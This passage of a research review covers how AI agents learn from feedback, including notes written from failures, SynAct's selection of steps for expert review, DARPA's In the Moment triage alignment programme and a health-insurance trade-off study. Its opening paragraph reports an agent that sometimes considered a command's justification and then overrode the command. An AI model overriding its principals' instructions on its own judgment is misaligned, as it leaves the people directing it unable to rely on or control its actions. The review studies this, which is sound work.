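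When the researchers added a one-sentence justification to each command, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly, and the agent sometimes considered the reason and then overrode the command. Fine-tuning on explanations had helped GPT-4o judge exceptions as people do, but this test could not show a similar benefit because it counted every departure from a command as a failure, including sensible exceptions.

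### How much do mistakes teach?

Agents can respond to recorded outcomes. But when an agent improves after a person or model studies its failures and rewrites its instructions, studying the failures may not have caused the improvement. The writer might have found better wording just by trying several versions and keeping the best.

In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had a large language model write notes for a smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B, which made decisions in online customer service. In both conditions, the larger model wrote notes, tested them and kept the better ones, but it read the smaller model's failed attempts in only one.

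| Notes for the smaller model | Accuracy on 2,997 decisions |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions only | 70.3% |
| Notes written without seeing failures | 76.8% |
| Notes written after seeing failures | 80.9% |

About 60% of the improvement came without any record of failures. Including that record added 4 percentage points, give or take 1.7. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 5 points as the smallest worthwhile gain.

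Before the larger model wrote either set of notes, the researchers had also told it the rules that the smaller model was supposed to follow. The result therefore shows that failures can help a model explain a rule it has been given, such as changing a customer's address before changing the items in an order, but it doesn't show that the model could discover the rule.

The advantage didn't carry over to complete customer-service conversations. The agent succeeded in 82.9% of them with standard instructions and 81.6% with the notes based on failures, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The notes changed the agent's behaviour as intended but didn't make it succeed more often.

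The researchers also tested single lessons on a benchmark for using software tools. None of the eight lessons based on failures passed a strict first test. One lesson written without using failures passed, apparently improving success by 4.9 points, but it showed no gain on 240 new tasks. On those tasks, a bland note telling the agent to handle each request with the available functions scored 4.5 points above the standard instructions. According to an audit completed before the researchers saw these results, 146 of the 240 tasks had defective scoring, mostly because the test would mark a correct response as wrong. The scores are therefore weak evidence either way.

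Zha and colleagues didn't compare their revised rules with rules revised for just as long by someone who couldn't see the model's errors, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from studying those errors. The same comparison would be just as useful for workplace records, even though the errors in this study came with fixed right answers instead of a human reviewer's judgments.

### Asking experts about decisions that matter

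An expert who reviews an agent's work may read through 17 steps to find the one that went wrong. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, try to find that step first. Their system, SynAct, has an agent attempt the same task eight times and looks for points where it was in the same situation but acted differently. It then measures how much the action reveals about the final outcome:

I(A; O) = H(O) - H(O | A).

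H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Suppose an agent handles the same batch eight times. In four attempts it checks the condition of the seal and holds the batch, and in the other four it skips the check and releases the batch. Knowing whether it checked the seal removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so this step scores 1 bit. If the agent also varies how it writes the date, but the format is unrelated to whether it holds the batch, that step scores about zero.

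SynAct can find important steps even when every attempt fails, because it doesn't require knowing which outcome is right. It sends the highest-scoring steps to an expert, who writes a short rule and describes the mistake that the rule should prevent. If the agent later fails a task and a model detects that mistake in the attempt, the agent tries again with the rule.

The researchers tested this with four models on four benchmarks, including database queries and customer service. Success rates rose in all 16 combinations, by 8.3 percentage points on average after one round of rules and 11.7 at whichever round scored best. But the "expert" was another AI model, Claude Opus, so the study doesn't show what human experts would write. The test also stopped whenever the first attempt succeeded, so a rule could never spoil a correct answer. An agent in an office often can't detect that its first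 attempt has failed.

The evidence for the method of choosing steps is weaker than the evidence for the rules. In the final version of the experiment, choosing steps by outcome improved results after one round about as much as choosing them at random. The method worked better when the expert was available during the task. In that setting, SynAct beat the other ways of deciding when to ask for help in 15 of 16 combinations.

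A factory would need a simulation to use this method, since the log records each real batch only once. The score also ignores how much an outcome matters, so someone still has to decide which steps deserve the expert's time. For example, a step that determines whether a dangerous batch leaves the factory can score 1 bit, the same as a step that determines which of two identical warehouses stores it.

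### Matching one person's way of deciding

The agents described so far learn how an office works or what a reviewer will say. In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), instead tries to match algorithms to particular people. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with medical triage in small military units, where medics decide whom to treat first, and then move on to mass-casualty events. DARPA hypothesises that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that can be aligned with them (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

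Researchers describe a decision-maker by attributes, such as risk aversion or concern for fairness. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each option shows a high or low level of an attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) describes an injured thief and an injured person who tried to stop him. An ordinary model chooses to treat the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the researchers instruct it to give strong weight to what people deserve, it chooses the other person.

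The scenarios in the 2024 dataset test one attribute at a time, so they don't show how much of one a medic would give up for another. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) allows several attributes at once, each with a target between 0 and 1, and counts the option closest to the targets as correct. If no option meets every target, the distance formula determines which compromise counts as correct. A medic who would give up a lot of fairness to avoid a little risk might choose differently. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an announcement by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, says that the phase that began in April 2025 addresses conflicts between attributes.

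DARPA's researchers want to know whether people would delegate to the algorithm. Their willingness to delegate wouldn't show that it decides well, because a medic might be happy to delegate to an algorithm that shares his mistakes.

The clearest test of a trade-off is a programme-funded study on choosing health insurance. A plan with a low monthly premium usually leaves the customer with higher bills if they become ill, so the choice depends on how much risk they will accept. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) uses three invented customers. Alex avoids risk (a risk tolerance of 0), Brie accepts a moderate amount (0.5) and Chad accepts a lot (1).

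The researchers compared two approaches on 1,000 questions, each with four options. The first was a system based on past cases, which learned from 5,000 labelled examples. For each option, it found similar cases, estimated the risk tolerance of someone who would choose that option, and picked the option whose estimate was closest to the customer's risk tolerance. For the second approach, the researchers gave GPT-4 or GPT-5 a description of the customer and asked for an answer five times. They then asked five more times using descriptions of the other two customers, counted those answers as votes against an option, and picked the option with the highest net vote.

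Overall, the case-based system and GPT-4 chose the right option 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 89.5% of the time. The language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but weaker for Brie, for whom the case-based system did better. If GPT-5 was always right for the other two, its average implies about 69% for Brie. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also fit the extremes. Expressing it as a number avoids this problem. Most real people are probably closer to Brie than to Alex or Chad.

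The researchers assigned the risk tolerances and used a neural network to work out which level each option implied. No real person chose any of these plans. The study therefore shows that a system can apply a trade-off someone has specified, but not whether it could infer one from a customer's past choices.

### One test of trade-offs

The five studies with detailed results differ in what their systems learned and in what counted as a right answer.

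| Study | What the system learned | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | Office conventions and predictions of a reviewer | Auditors' decisions |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor | Users' conventions | Following the corrections |
| Mitra and Saluja | Conventions for customer service and using tools | Fixed answers |
| Liu, Li and Klinkner | Conventions for completing tasks | Automatic checks |
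| Mainali and colleagues | A trade-off between cost and risk | Choices assigned to invented customers |

Only the health-insurance study tests a trade-off, and none of the five tests whether an agent can recover one from real people's decisions.

*XChoice* (2026) presents a way to run such a test. The method fits the same model of choice to decisions by people and by language models, then compares the weights and trade-offs that the two sets of decisions imply and how strongly each responds to limits such as time or money. The paper evaluates existing models and doesn't build an agent from a record, but a developer could apply the same comparison to an agent trained on the inspector's log.

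The test cases would have to vary the consequences of a delay as well as the risk. Otherwise, an agent that had learned only the inspector's usual risk cutoff, as an office convention, would match her decisions.
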